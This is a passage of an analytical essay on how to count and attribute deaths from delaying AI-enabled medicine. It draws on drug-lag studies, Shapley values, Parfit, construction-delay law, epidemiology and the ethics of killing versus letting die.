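The data also can't yet show how many deaths the cars prevent. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, so the cars would have saved less than one life even if they had killed no one. Kalra and another RAND researcher, Susan Paddock, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was as safe as human drivers.

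### Drugs that drew on threatened research

Another difficulty in counting deaths from slower science is working out which inventions would be missing. In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. (Clancy also made the model of a pause in science described earlier.) They used reviewers' scores for past grant applications to find which grants would not have been funded if the budget had been 40% smaller. They then searched the patents on newer drugs for references to research paid for by those grants.

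More than half of the small-molecule drugs (mostly pills) approved between 2000 and 2023 had a patent that cited at least one such piece of research. But only a few percent had a patent that acknowledged funding from one of the grants.

Neither figure measures how many drugs would not exist without the research. A patent may cite a paper that the inventors could have managed without, such as one describing a standard method. An essential discovery may also have become so familiar that nobody cites it. Azoulay and colleagues therefore describe the drugs as linked to the research.

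Even if a drug did depend on a discovery, someone else might have made the discovery soon afterward. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in the 1960s that this is normal in science. With Elinor Barber, he studied 264 discoveries that had been made independently more than once. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 85 had three or more. Merton thought that others would also have made many of the discoveries credited to one person if they hadn't stopped work on learning that someone had beaten them to it. These cases show that losing one researcher or grant often only delays a discovery, though they can't show what share of all discoveries would have been repeated.

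Estimates of the deaths caused by a research cut can differ greatly depending on whether drugs are assumed to be lost or delayed. Suppose a budget cut affects research linked to 100 drugs, each of which prevents 1,000 deaths a year. If we assume that none of the drugs would exist, the cut causes 100,000 deaths every year. If 80 would still have arrived on time and the other 20 three years late, it causes 60,000 deaths in total.

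The same problem will affect claims about AI. If every laboratory uses AI, every new drug will be linked to it, including drugs that people would have found just as quickly without it. Merton's argument supports the earlier point that a pause by one AI company would delay few cures, but it gives much less reason to think the same of a worldwide moratorium. People make the same discovery at about the same time partly because they have the same tools and knowledge, and a moratorium would withhold advanced AI from all of them.

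### Where the counts go wrong

The easiest mistake is to count the delay from when a technology first exists in some form, instead of from when people could have used it. Wesseler and Zilberman may have made this mistake with Golden Rice. Someone counting deaths from a delay in AI would make the same mistake by blaming a treaty for years that developers would have needed anyway to solve a technical problem.

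A count will also be too high if it assumes that every patient who could benefit from a technology would receive it. If only half of the patients who could benefit from AI-enabled medicine ever received it, as with blood pressure drugs in the 1970s, a delay would cause about half as many deaths as the count suggests.

Some errors make the estimated toll of delay too small. Gieringer left out drugs that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much, and a count based on known AI projects would also miss cures that nobody has thought of yet. The harm from faster approval can be undercounted too. Philipson and colleagues looked for it but probably missed most of it, because a single drug did so much damage. For AI, the net count could likewise depend on one rare disaster that doesn't appear in data from ordinary years.

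The most convincing evidence of a drug lag came from comparing the United States with Britain, where patients got many drugs earlier. Researchers could make a similar comparison if one country delayed AI and others did not. If the whole world delayed it, there would be no country to compare against, so they would have to model when cures would have come without the delay, as Peltzman did for new drugs.

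## How should deaths be divided when several things cause the delay?

Even if researchers knew exactly how long AI had been delayed, they would still have to work out what caused the delay. Export controls might make chips scarce while a licensing law held up training and a shortage of electricity held up data centres. If separate groups each estimate the deaths due to one obstacle, the sum of their estimates can be far too high.

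### Obstacles at the same time and one after another

Suppose advanced AI would arrive in 2030 if nothing held it up. Chip limits alone would delay it until 2032, and a licensing rule alone until 2033. Both are in force, and developers can apply for licences while they wait for chips, so AI arrives in 2033.

A study of the chip limits would attribute two years of delay to them, which means 62 million deaths on the illustrative numbers. A study of the licensing rule would attribute three years and 93 million deaths to it. Adding these gives five years and 155 million deaths, but that counts the first two years twice. AI is only three years late, so the true total is 93 million.

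The years do add up if the obstacles act one after another. Suppose the licensing rule instead requires three years of tests on the finished system. The chip limits then delay its completion to 2032, and the tests delay its release to 2035. AI is five years late, which causes 155 million deaths. Removing the chip limits would save two years and removing the tests would save three, so it is clear how to divide the deaths between them.

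Many real obstacles overlap only partly. If the licensing rule required a year of paperwork before training and two years of tests afterward, developers could do the paperwork while they waited for chips, but not the tests. AI would then arrive in 2034, and the delay would cause 124 million deaths. The Golden Rice dispute was partly about this kind of overlap, because breeders had technical problems to solve while regulators held the crop back.

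### What would removing one obstacle achieve?

Under the but-for test, something causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the original example, AI arrives in 2033 with or without the chip limits, because the licensing rule would delay it until then. The chip limits have a year of slack and cause no delay or deaths. Without the licensing rule, AI would arrive in 2032, so the rule causes one year of delay and 31 million deaths.

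The two results account for only one of the three years. Only removing both obstacles would have prevented the other two years of delay and 62 million deaths.

These are still the right numbers for a government that can change only one of the two policies. Lifting the chip limits alone would save nobody, lifting the licensing rule alone would save 31 million people, and lifting both would save 93 million. If the licensing rule had already been lifted, lifting the chip limits would save 62 million people.

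Often nobody knows whether the other policy will stay in place. If there is a 10% chance that a court will strike down the licensing rule before it delays anything, lifting the chip limits has a 10% chance of shortening the delay by two years. In expectation, lifting them shortens the delay by 0.2 years and saves 6.2 million lives.

The but-for test can also give a sum that is too high. Developers who are short of chips can partly compensate with better algorithms, and developers who are short of researchers can run more experiments. Suppose that, for this reason, a limit on chips and a ban on hiring foreign researchers together delay AI by two years, but neither would delay it alone. Removing either would prevent the whole delay, so the test attributes all 62 million deaths to each, which gives a sum of 124 million, twice the true number.

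The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends results like this. If two judges on a panel of three vote for a debater, the debater and both judges were each responsible for the win, because any of them could have changed the result. Similarly, removing either policy would have prevented the delay. The mistake is to add the two figures and call the sum a number of deaths.

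### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a way to divide a total among its causes. We add the causes one at a time, note how much each one adds, repeat this for every possible order, and average the results for each cause. If we start with the chip limits, they add two years and the licensing rule then adds one. If we start with the licensing rule, it adds three years and the chip limits add none. On average, the chip limits add one year and the licensing rule adds two.

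| Deaths attributed to | Chip limits | Licensing rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each obstacle as if it were the only one | 62 million | 93 million | 155 million |
| Each obstacle by the but-for test, with the other in force | None | 31 million | 31 million |
| Each obstacle by its Shapley value | 31 million | 62 million | 93 million |

When obstacles run at the same time, we can get the Shapley values more quickly by dividing each year of the delay equally among the obstacles that would have caused it on their own. The chip limits and the licensing rule would each have caused the first two years, so they share those years, while only the licensing rule would have caused the third. If a power shortage alone would also have delayed AI until 2031, all three obstacles would share the first year. The power shortage would then account for four months of the delay, the chip limits for ten and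 the licensing rule for 22. Economists have used the same method to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that Shapley values measure impact better than the but-for test. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the but-for test gives neither any credit, while Shapley values give each of them half. In another example, ten people copy a harmful AI model and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Under the but-for test, nobody did any harm, because the other nine would have released it anyway. Shapley values assign each person a tenth of the damage.

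The Shapley value is the only formula that has all of the following properties. The shares always add up to the total. Causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a total has two parts, each cause's shares of the parts add up to its share of the whole.

Sempere also thinks people would make better decisions if they used Shapley values. Suppose a project worth 100 units needs twenty people, each of whom could instead produce 10 units alone. By the but-for test, each participant is responsible for all 100 units, so they all join. Each participant's Shapley value is only 5, so people who used Shapley values would work alone and produce 200 units in total.

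But this works only if people choose before anyone has committed. If nineteen people have already joined and can't leave, the twentieth should join too, even though choosing by Shapley value would still mean working alone. Working alone would gain 10 units and lose 100.

### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit had raised a similar objection in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The first mistake is to think that people who do good together each produce a share of the total. In one example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners only if all four help, but one of them could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. Fifty more people would die if that person left, yet leaving looks better when shares are counted, because the person's share of the miners is only 25.

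In another example, four people are enough to save the miners and a fifth is available. If all five take part, each one's share is twenty lives. But the fifth could save ten other people instead, and should do so, because the miners will survive anyway.

The rescuers in these examples are interchangeable, so each one's Shapley value is the equal share that Parfit rejects. His own rule is to choose the act that results in people benefiting most, regardless of who else contributes.

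The same mistake in AI policy could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the licensing rule is certain to stay, and a government has time to pass only one reform. It could lift the chip limits, which have a Shapley value of 31 million deaths, or fund a vaccination campaign that would save a million people. The government should fund the vaccines, because lifting the chip limits would save no one while the licensing rule remains.

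Shapley values are better suited to dividing a bill. If the agencies behind the two policies agreed to fund medical research in proportion to the delay they had caused, a one-to-two split would cover the whole cost, with both agencies paying a share.

Even then, the shares depend on what counts as one cause. In Sempere's example, a charity's reminders raise the vaccination rate among ten million people in an Indian state from 30% to 35%. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. Similarly, if two agencies each had a licensing rule that would delay AI until 2033, the chip limits' share of the delay would fall from 12 months to eight, although AI would arrive no later.

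Shapley values also take a lot of work to calculate. With ten obstacles, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and someone would have to estimate when AI would arrive under each.

### Two gunmen and one victim

The second mistake Parfit describes is to consider only what each act does by itself. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. If only one of them had fired, the victim would still have died, so neither made the outcome worse. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, because they killed the victim together.

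He defines the group that did the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. For the first two years of the AI delay, this group is the chip limits and the licensing rule, which together cause 62 million deaths. For the third year, it is the licensing rule alone, which causes another 31 million. This account is more accurate than any division of the deaths between the two policies, because it shows that a government must lift both to prevent most of the deaths.

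There isn't always one smallest group. Suppose a committee of three votes unanimously to extend a moratorium by a year, when two votes would have been enough. No member could have prevented the extension alone, but any two could have. Parfit recognised this problem and discussed a similar case in which five people take part in a rescue that needs only four.

In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) changed his mind about the second mistake and wrote that "the mistake was mine". He now thought we could judge each act separately, as long as we judged it by what the person had reason to expect. If there is any chance that others will act differently, doing the right thing might help, and often it can't make matters worse. Someone who votes against the moratorium can't rule out that another member will do the same.

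This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which lifting the chip limits saved an expected 6.2 million lives because the licensing rule might not survive. If the rule were certain to survive, lifting the limits would save nobody, and the draft's reasoning would not support lifting them.

The chapter *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the appeal to what a group does together, and suggests that such acts are wrong because of what each person intends. Intentions may determine how much to blame the officials behind each policy, but they don't affect when AI arrives or how many people die.

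### How the law divides a late building

When a building is finished late and both the contractor and the client are at fault, courts have to divide the delay between them. A contractor who is late usually owes the client a fixed sum for each week. If the client caused the delay, the contractor gets an extension and may also claim extra costs.

The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), which offers guidance for English contracts, discusses a case much like the AI example. A contractor's mistake will delay a building's completion by five weeks, from 21 January to 25 February. A few weeks after the mistake, the employer orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 to 14 February. On one view, both caused the delay in those two weeks, because either would have been enough. On the other, the employer's change caused no delay, because the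 building was already going to be finished after 14 February. The Society recommends the second view, which recent decisions by lower English courts also support.

By the same reasoning, if the licensing rule came first, it caused all three years of the AI delay and the chip limits caused none. If the chip limits came first, they caused two years and the licensing rule caused one. The Shapley values are the averages of these two results, whereas the English approach uses only the actual order. Relying on that order may be sensible when a contract says who bears which risks, but it is less sensible for counting deaths, since the number of people each policy could save doesn't depend on which came first.

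English lawyers call a delay concurrent only if it has at least two effective causes "of approximately equal causative potency". Pinsent Masons' *Consequences of concurrent delay on construction projects* describes this 2002 definition as generally accepted. Such delays are very rare. The contractor gets the extra time but usually no extra money. According to CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England*, this is because the contractor can't show that it would have avoided the costs without the employer's actions. Each side then bears its own losses from the delay.

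The arbitrator Franco Mastrandrea argues in *Concurrent delay in construction* that this definition is too narrow. If two subcontractors each fail to finish work that the whole building depends on, both cause the delay, even if they fail at different times or one failure is much larger. He would let courts divide responsibility between them. As a precedent, he cites a 1970 appeal over a 58-week delay. One judge said it was impossible to find that the defendants had caused all of the delay or none of it, and sent the case back for someone to assess their part.

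Scottish courts have gone further. In *City Inn v Shepherd Construction* (2010), a dispute over a late hotel, the Court of Session held that if neither cause is dominant, the decision-maker can divide the delay in a fair and reasonable way. Like Shapley values, this approach assigns part of the delay to each side, but it relies on judgement rather than a formula, so two judges could divide the same delay differently.

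### One death, several causes

The causes of a death can overlap, just as the causes of a delay can. Suppose a child dies of malaria in 2034, and that a bed net, a vaccine still in slow trials, or a treatment that AI would have found by then without the moratorium would each have prevented the death. An aid charity, a campaigner for faster trials and an opponent of the moratorium can each correctly say that solving the problem they work on would have saved the child. Adding their figures together would count the same death three times.

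The next table uses invented percentages to show how large the overlap can be. It assumes that nets would prevent 50% of malaria deaths, the vaccine 60% and AI's treatment 80%, and that each works just as well among people the others have failed to protect.

| Deaths per 100 from malaria due to | Counted alone | Counted after the other two problems are solved | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bed nets | 50 | 4 | 23 |
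| Slow vaccine trials | 60 | 6 | 29 |
| Late AI | 80 | 16 | 44 |
| Sum | 190 | 26 | 96 |

Nets would cut the 100 deaths to 50, the vaccine would cut those to 20, and AI would cut those to four. Solving all three problems would therefore prevent 96 deaths, but the separate counts add up to nearly twice as many.

The number of deaths attributed to the AI delay falls from 80 to 16 if nets and vaccines arrive in the meantime, so 16 is the right number for a forecaster who expects them to arrive. The figure of 80 assumes that nothing else changes, so it can't be combined with an assumption that nets will save 50 people.

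### Why attributable fractions can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists call the share of cases due to a particular cause its attributable fraction. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, show why these fractions can add up to more than 100%. Their example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
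| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12. If they had never smoked, it would be 3, so smoking accounts for nine of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, it would be 4, so drinking accounts for eight of the 12, or 67%. The percentages add up to 142% because six of the cases need both smoking and drinking, and so are counted in both percentages. Another three cases need only smoking, two need only drinking, and one would have happened anyway.

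Every disease has many such causes, so Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit. They use this to correct critics of a 1970s proposal by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health that exposures at work might cause as much as 40% of cancer. The critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left. But smoking and asbestos can cause a worker's cancer together, and that case then counts towards both shares. Similarly, an estimate of 31 million deaths from late AI isn't refuted by the fact that tobacco, poverty and polluted air already account for many of them.

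Rothman and Greenland would also reject the Shapley values in the malaria table. They describe a breed of chicken whose legs turn yellow only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds every breed yellow corn will think the colour is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only this breed and varies the feed will think it comes from the diet. They see no reasonable way to divide the cause between genes and diet. Shapley values would assign half to each, but that split wouldn't help either farmer work out how to change the colour.

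*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) adds that such a fraction measures preventable deaths only if we can name an intervention that would prevent them. Surgery and better diets could both reduce obesity but wouldn't have the same effect on deaths. For the same reason, "deaths from late AI" should refer to a specific change. A moratorium and a war that destroyed chip factories might both delay AI by three years, but the war would also leave hospitals without equipment.

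### Deaths brought forward

Attributable fractions can also be too low. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) distinguish excess cases, which would not have happened by a certain date without the exposure, from all cases in which the exposure played a part.

In their example, soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, and 24 develop leukaemia within twenty years, six of them in the last five years. Suppose the radiation made every case come five years early. Without it, only those last six soldiers would not yet have had leukaemia at twenty years, so the excess is six cases, or 25% of the total. But the radiation harmed all 24. The excess would be the same if the radiation had instead caused six new cases and left the other 18 soldiers unaffected, so comparing the soldiers with people who weren't exposed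 would not show which had happened.

The number of excess deaths in a group falls to zero once everyone in it would have died anyway. Rabies killed nearly everyone who developed symptoms in the nineteenth century, but all Americans born in 1860 would have died by now without it. If we count excess deaths among them up to today, we attribute none to rabies.

A count of deaths from delayed AI has the same problem. Suppose a patient dies in 2034 because a cure was late, and would otherwise have lived until 2050. A count that stops in 2040 includes one extra death, but a count that stops in 2060 includes none, because the patient would have died by then anyway. The patient loses 16 years of life in both cases.

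### Curing one disease at a time

How much life a cure adds depends on what people would die of next. Keyfitz (1977) calculated in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?* that a cure for cancer would prevent 350,000 American deaths in its first year, almost 18% of the total. But at 1964 death rates, eliminating cancer would raise the life expectancy of American men by only 2.265 years, or about 3%, because most cancer patients are old enough that heart disease or something else would soon kill them.

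The first-year figure is still correct. Keyfitz's estimate of the death rate at the relevant ages implies that only about 24 of every 30,000 people saved from cancer in one month would die of something else that month. Over the following decades, more and more of them would die of other causes, and the number of deaths per year would climb back towards its old level.

The gains in life expectancy from curing different diseases can't simply be added together either. Suppose people face a constant 3% risk of death each year, made up of 1% from cancer, 1% from heart disease and 1% from everything else. They can expect to live another 33 years. Curing either cancer or heart disease would raise that to 50 years, a gain of 17. Curing both would raise it to 100, a gain of 67, which is twice the sum of the separate gains. Someone saved from cancer can still die of heart disease, so each cure adds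 more years once the other exists.

In the malaria example, adding up the separate benefits of nets, vaccines and drugs gives too high a total, because they would often save the same person from the same disease. By contrast, adding up the separate gains in life expectancy from cures for different diseases underestimates the total.

These calculations assume that the diseases are independent. Keyfitz thought that people who get cancer are probably more likely than others to have heart disease, in which case curing cancer alone would add even less than 2.265 years. He suggested that if both diseases are products of ageing, medicine should try to treat ageing itself.

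We can use the same reasoning to convert 31 million deaths a year from delayed AI into years of life. Suppose AI-enabled medicine halved the risk of death at every age but people still aged as they do now. Life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Such medicine would save about half of the people who would otherwise have died in a given year, so an average gain of eight years for everyone means about 16 years for each person saved. A one-year delay would then mean losing about 500 million years of life (31 million × 16). If AI made people biologically young instead, the loss could be many times larger.

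## Are these deaths harms caused by the delay or benefits forgone?

Two people can agree that a one-year delay would lead to 31 million extra deaths and still disagree about whether the delay would kill anyone. One may think the delay harms the people who die, and the other that disease kills them and the delay only withholds a benefit. Which of them is right affects how much justification a delay needs and whether its supporters deserve blame.

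### "A form of murder"

Andreessen took an extreme version of the first view when he called such deaths "a form of murder" in his manifesto. He also used the manifesto to denounce efforts to regulate technology, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). But slowing AI need not be murder even if it leads to deaths, because murder normally requires an intention to kill, or at least extreme recklessness, and most people who want a pause hope it will save lives.

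A delay might still kill people without being murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* distinguishes killing someone from intending a death. A driver can kill a pedestrian by accident, and a person who lets a child drown in order to inherit a fortune intends the death without killing the child.

### The exchange between Barnett and a critic

Readers of Bostrom's paper debated this question on LessWrong. Barnett praised Bostrom for showing that a pause would probably "cause grave harm to billions of currently living people". A critic replied that people sue a factory whose pollution gives them cancer, because it has harmed them, but they don't sue a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure or an agency that refuses a grant.

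Barnett answered that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine harms patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. In Barnett's view, a scientist who retires only declines to help.

The critic agreed about the gun but denied that the harm depended on force, since a surgeon who chooses to walk out mid-operation also harms the patient. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but future patients have no right to the scientist's work unless the public has already paid for it.

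Barnett didn't see why lawsuits mattered, since the patient is dead whether or not anyone can sue. The critic then conceded that the patients suffer a harm, but blamed the disease, not the regulator. The critic argued that the word "harm" puts an unfair burden on supporters of regulation, because people demand a better justification for a policy that does harm than for one that fails to prevent it. The critic preferred "cost", which Bostrom uses, but complained that even this word implies that going ahead is the default.

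American tort law gives Barnett some support. People usually have no legal duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who intentionally stops a third person from giving necessary aid can be liable for the result. Recreation Law's *Stopping a rescue when someone is willing to perform may create liability* (2011) describes a case in which the courts refused to dismiss such a claim over the death of a person who did not receive CPR.

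Dying patients had less success against the FDA in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, a case about drugs that had passed only early safety tests. *Live or Let Die* (2008) recounts that a three-judge panel ruled for the patients two to one, but the full court vacated the decision. The patients' lawyers had compared the FDA to someone who blocks a rescue, but the court rejected the comparison because nobody had shown that the drugs were safe, let alone necessary to save anyone.

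### Who started the fatal sequence?

The philosopher Philippa Foot argues in *Killing and Letting Die* that a person is the agent of a death if they start the sequence of events that leads to it or keep that sequence going, but not if they only let it run its course.

Foot compares two rescues. In one, we are driving to save five people from the tide and can't stop to help someone else in danger. In the other, a person is trapped on the road, and we can reach the five only by driving over that person. Either way one person would die and five would live, but Foot thinks we may drive on only in the first case. People have a right that others not interfere with them, and it usually takes more to override that right than to override a claim to help.

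By this test, a moratorium lets people die rather than killing them. The government didn't give anyone cancer, and the cancer would have been just as deadly if nobody had ever thought of AI. The government does interfere with the developers, but if that wrongs anyone, it wrongs them. The critic made a similar point about the scientist.

Letting someone die can still be as bad as killing. James Rachels compared a man who drowns a young cousin in the bath with one who finds the cousin drowning and does nothing, and judged the two equally bad. Foot accepts this because we have a duty to look after children, but says that duties to help are easier to override than the duty not to kill. Governments also have special duties to their own citizens, so a government that delayed cures for a trivial reason could do something terrible without killing anyone.

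### Is blocking a rescuer killing?

Blocking a rescue is harder to classify than failing to attempt one. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) tries to explain why some cases look like killing and others like letting die. In one of his examples, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away. In another, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop the payment. The enemy seems to kill the jumper, while you seem only to let the villagers die.

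McMahan says that withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the person who withdraws it also provided it, and only if the aid either requires more from that person or has not yet started to work.

These conditions distinguish a voluntary pause from a government ban. A company that stops its own research withdraws its own aid before it has helped any patient, so at worst it lets people die. A government that bans the research blocks someone else's aid, which would count as killing. But the net and the money already existed, and it isn't clear that anyone can withdraw a cure that nobody has invented.

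Other philosophers classify blocked rescues differently. The table applies five of their accounts to AI.

| Account | A government bans the research | A company stops its own research |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn: removing a protection is doing harm | Does harm | Allows harm |
| Rickless: removing a protection is allowing harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| McMahan: it depends on who provided the aid and whether it was working | Kills | Lets die |
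| Hanser: preventing a rescue is a third category, worse than letting die if the resources belong to someone else | Worse than letting die | Lets die |
| Barry and Øverland: enabling harm is a third category, between doing and allowing | In between | Allows harm |

On all but one of these accounts, the ban is worse than failing to help, so Barnett is right that blocking progress differs from not contributing to it. Fewer support the stronger claim that a ban is as bad as killing.

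Barnett's gunman also makes the ban look worse than it may be, because we assume that a gunman has no good reason to stop the operation. Rickless thinks that malice similarly distorts our judgement of the enemy with the net. Rickless says that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would be letting the first person die, not killing them. A fairer comparison for a moratorium might be an inspector who closes an operating theatre because a faulty oxygen supply could blow up the hospital. A patient on the waiting list might die, but few people would call the inspector a killer if the danger was real.

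### A rescue that may fail or kill

Uncertainty doesn't by itself turn killing into letting die. Someone who poisons a victim with a dose that has a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim if it works. If advanced AI has only a 60% chance of producing cures, the expected deaths from a delay are 40% lower than if cures were certain, but this doesn't settle whether delaying kills people or lets them die.

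It also makes little difference that nobody can name the patients in advance. In one of Foot's examples, people send poisoned food to a poor country. They may not know who will eat it, but they kill whoever does. With a delay in AI, we might never learn which patients an earlier cure would have saved. That would make it very hard to compensate their families, but the patients would still have died.

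The danger from the rescue itself matters much more. Foot says we may not make a substance that would save many people if we know that making it will expose one person to deadly fumes, even as a side effect. Developers who launch AI that might kill everyone risk starting a fatal sequence, whereas a government that delays it lets existing diseases continue. On Foot's account, the rule against killing therefore counts more strongly against a reckless launch than against a delay.

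AI differs from the fumes because the deaths it might cause aren't certain, and because the people it endangers are also the people it might save. Bostrom therefore compares it to surgery. But patients consent to surgery, and Haggstrom objected that nobody has asked the world's population for its consent.

The philosopher Charlotte Unruh suggests another defense of a risky launch. Unruh thinks the special objection to doing harm applies only if an act raises someone's risk in advance. A launch that made everyone safer would then need no special justification. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Unruh's view has an extra "not", which seems to reverse it.)

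An early launch probably wouldn't make everyone safer, because young people are unlikely to die during a year's wait. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% now and 18% after a year of safety work, and AI-enabled medicine halves everyone's risk of death as soon as AI is launched. Launching now rather than waiting a year would then raise the risk of dying within about a year for anyone whose risk would otherwise be below 5%, which includes most people under their late seventies.

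In the debate over drug approval, the strongest charge against regulators comes from the philosopher Jessica Flanigan, who argues that officials kill patients when they keep unapproved drugs from them, and would deserve blame even if the approval rules saved lives overall. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Flanigan emphasises that patients may refuse a treatment even if they will predictably die without it, but may not choose a risky one. This argument works best when the risk falls on the patient who accepts it. It is weaker for advanced AI, because one person can't accept the risk of extinction on behalf of everyone else.

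### Harm as being worse off

On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off had it not happened, regardless of who started the sequence of events. We make the same comparison for a whole population when we count extra deaths, so on this account a delay harms everyone an earlier cure would have saved.

The account has trouble with failures to benefit. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harms him by keeping them, though Batman seems only to have withheld a present. The account also implies that the scientist who retires early harms every patient the cure would have saved, and that a legislature that declines to subsidise AI harms everyone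 the subsidy would have saved.

Justin Klocksiem tries to defend the account by arguing that a harm can exist without anyone having done it. On his view, Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't do it, because he played no active part in making Robin worse off and broke no obligation. The critic reached nearly the same position about regulators. But Carlson and colleagues doubt that Batman's act can be a harm to Robin without Batman having harmed him. Just as someone who gives a kick has kicked, someone who does a thing that is a harm to Robin has surely harmed Robin.

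In another of their cases, Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one. The account implies that the gift harms Robin. It also implies that a law that brought cures forward by four years would harm patients if lawmakers would otherwise have passed one that brought them forward by five.

Most people would say the Joker harmed Robin if he stole the clubs after Batman had left them on Robin's porch. Whether a ban on AI is more like keeping the clubs or stealing them depends partly on whether patients have any claim to a cure that doesn't exist yet.

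Philosophers have proposed other comparisons. Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, compares an act only with the alternatives relevant in the situation. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline, which compares people with how they were before. By that standard, a patient who dies of cancer is worse off than before and so is harmed, but we would still have to decide whether the delay or the cancer caused the harm.

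### Which policy is the default?

Wording can change people's preferences even when the outcomes are identical. In a 1980s experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for treating a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described the first plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described it as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% did. Saying that a delay kills 31 million people may likewise persuade more listeners than saying that going ahead saves them.

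The philosopher Frances Kamm takes the default to be what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except in overdetermined cases like that of the two gunmen. So the default depends on the agent. If a government does nothing, developers carry on and the cures arrive sooner, so a ban makes patients worse off than they would be by default. If developers do nothing, people die of the same diseases as now, and nobody faces any danger from AI. A government can therefore be responsible for blocking the cures while developers are responsible for the danger.

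Another philosopher, Colombo, objects that Kamm's rule may also presuppose a particular account of doing and allowing. And it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean for a government that already funds research, enforces patents and restricts chip exports.

### What depends on the word "harm"

Many conclusions hold whether these deaths are harms or forgone benefits. A government can compare the deaths from a delay with the deaths it prevents, or decide which obstacle to remove, without settling whether either policy kills anyone. The launch dates Bostrom finds best don't depend on the distinction either. Andreessen's accusation does, and so does Flanigan's view that officials can be to blame for rules that save lives overall. People seeking compensation would normally also have to show that someone did harm.

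Whether a delay needs more than an ordinary justification also depends on whether these deaths are harms caused or benefits forgone. Suppose we count killing someone as ten times as bad as letting them die. The table shows how much a one-year delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

| Who kills? | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| Neither those who delay AI nor those who launch it | 0.4 percentage points |
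| Only those who delay it | 4 percentage points |
| Only those who launch it | 0.04 percentage points |
| Both | 0.4 percentage points |

In the earlier example, the first year of safety work lowers the risk by two percentage points, which justifies the delay in every row except the second. To argue against that delay, Barnett would need to show both that delaying AI is killing and that launching a dangerous system is not. Otherwise, Barnett would have to argue that the risk is very low, and Barnett admits that the case for acceleration largely depends on this.

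McMahan had doubts about giving the distinction so much weight. Stafforini's *doing and allowing* quotes a passage in which McMahan imagines a choice between killing one person and letting two die. He asks whether the way someone acts on that one occasion could matter more than the whole of the extra life lost. Giving the distinction a weight of ten would require us to let nine people die rather than kill one.
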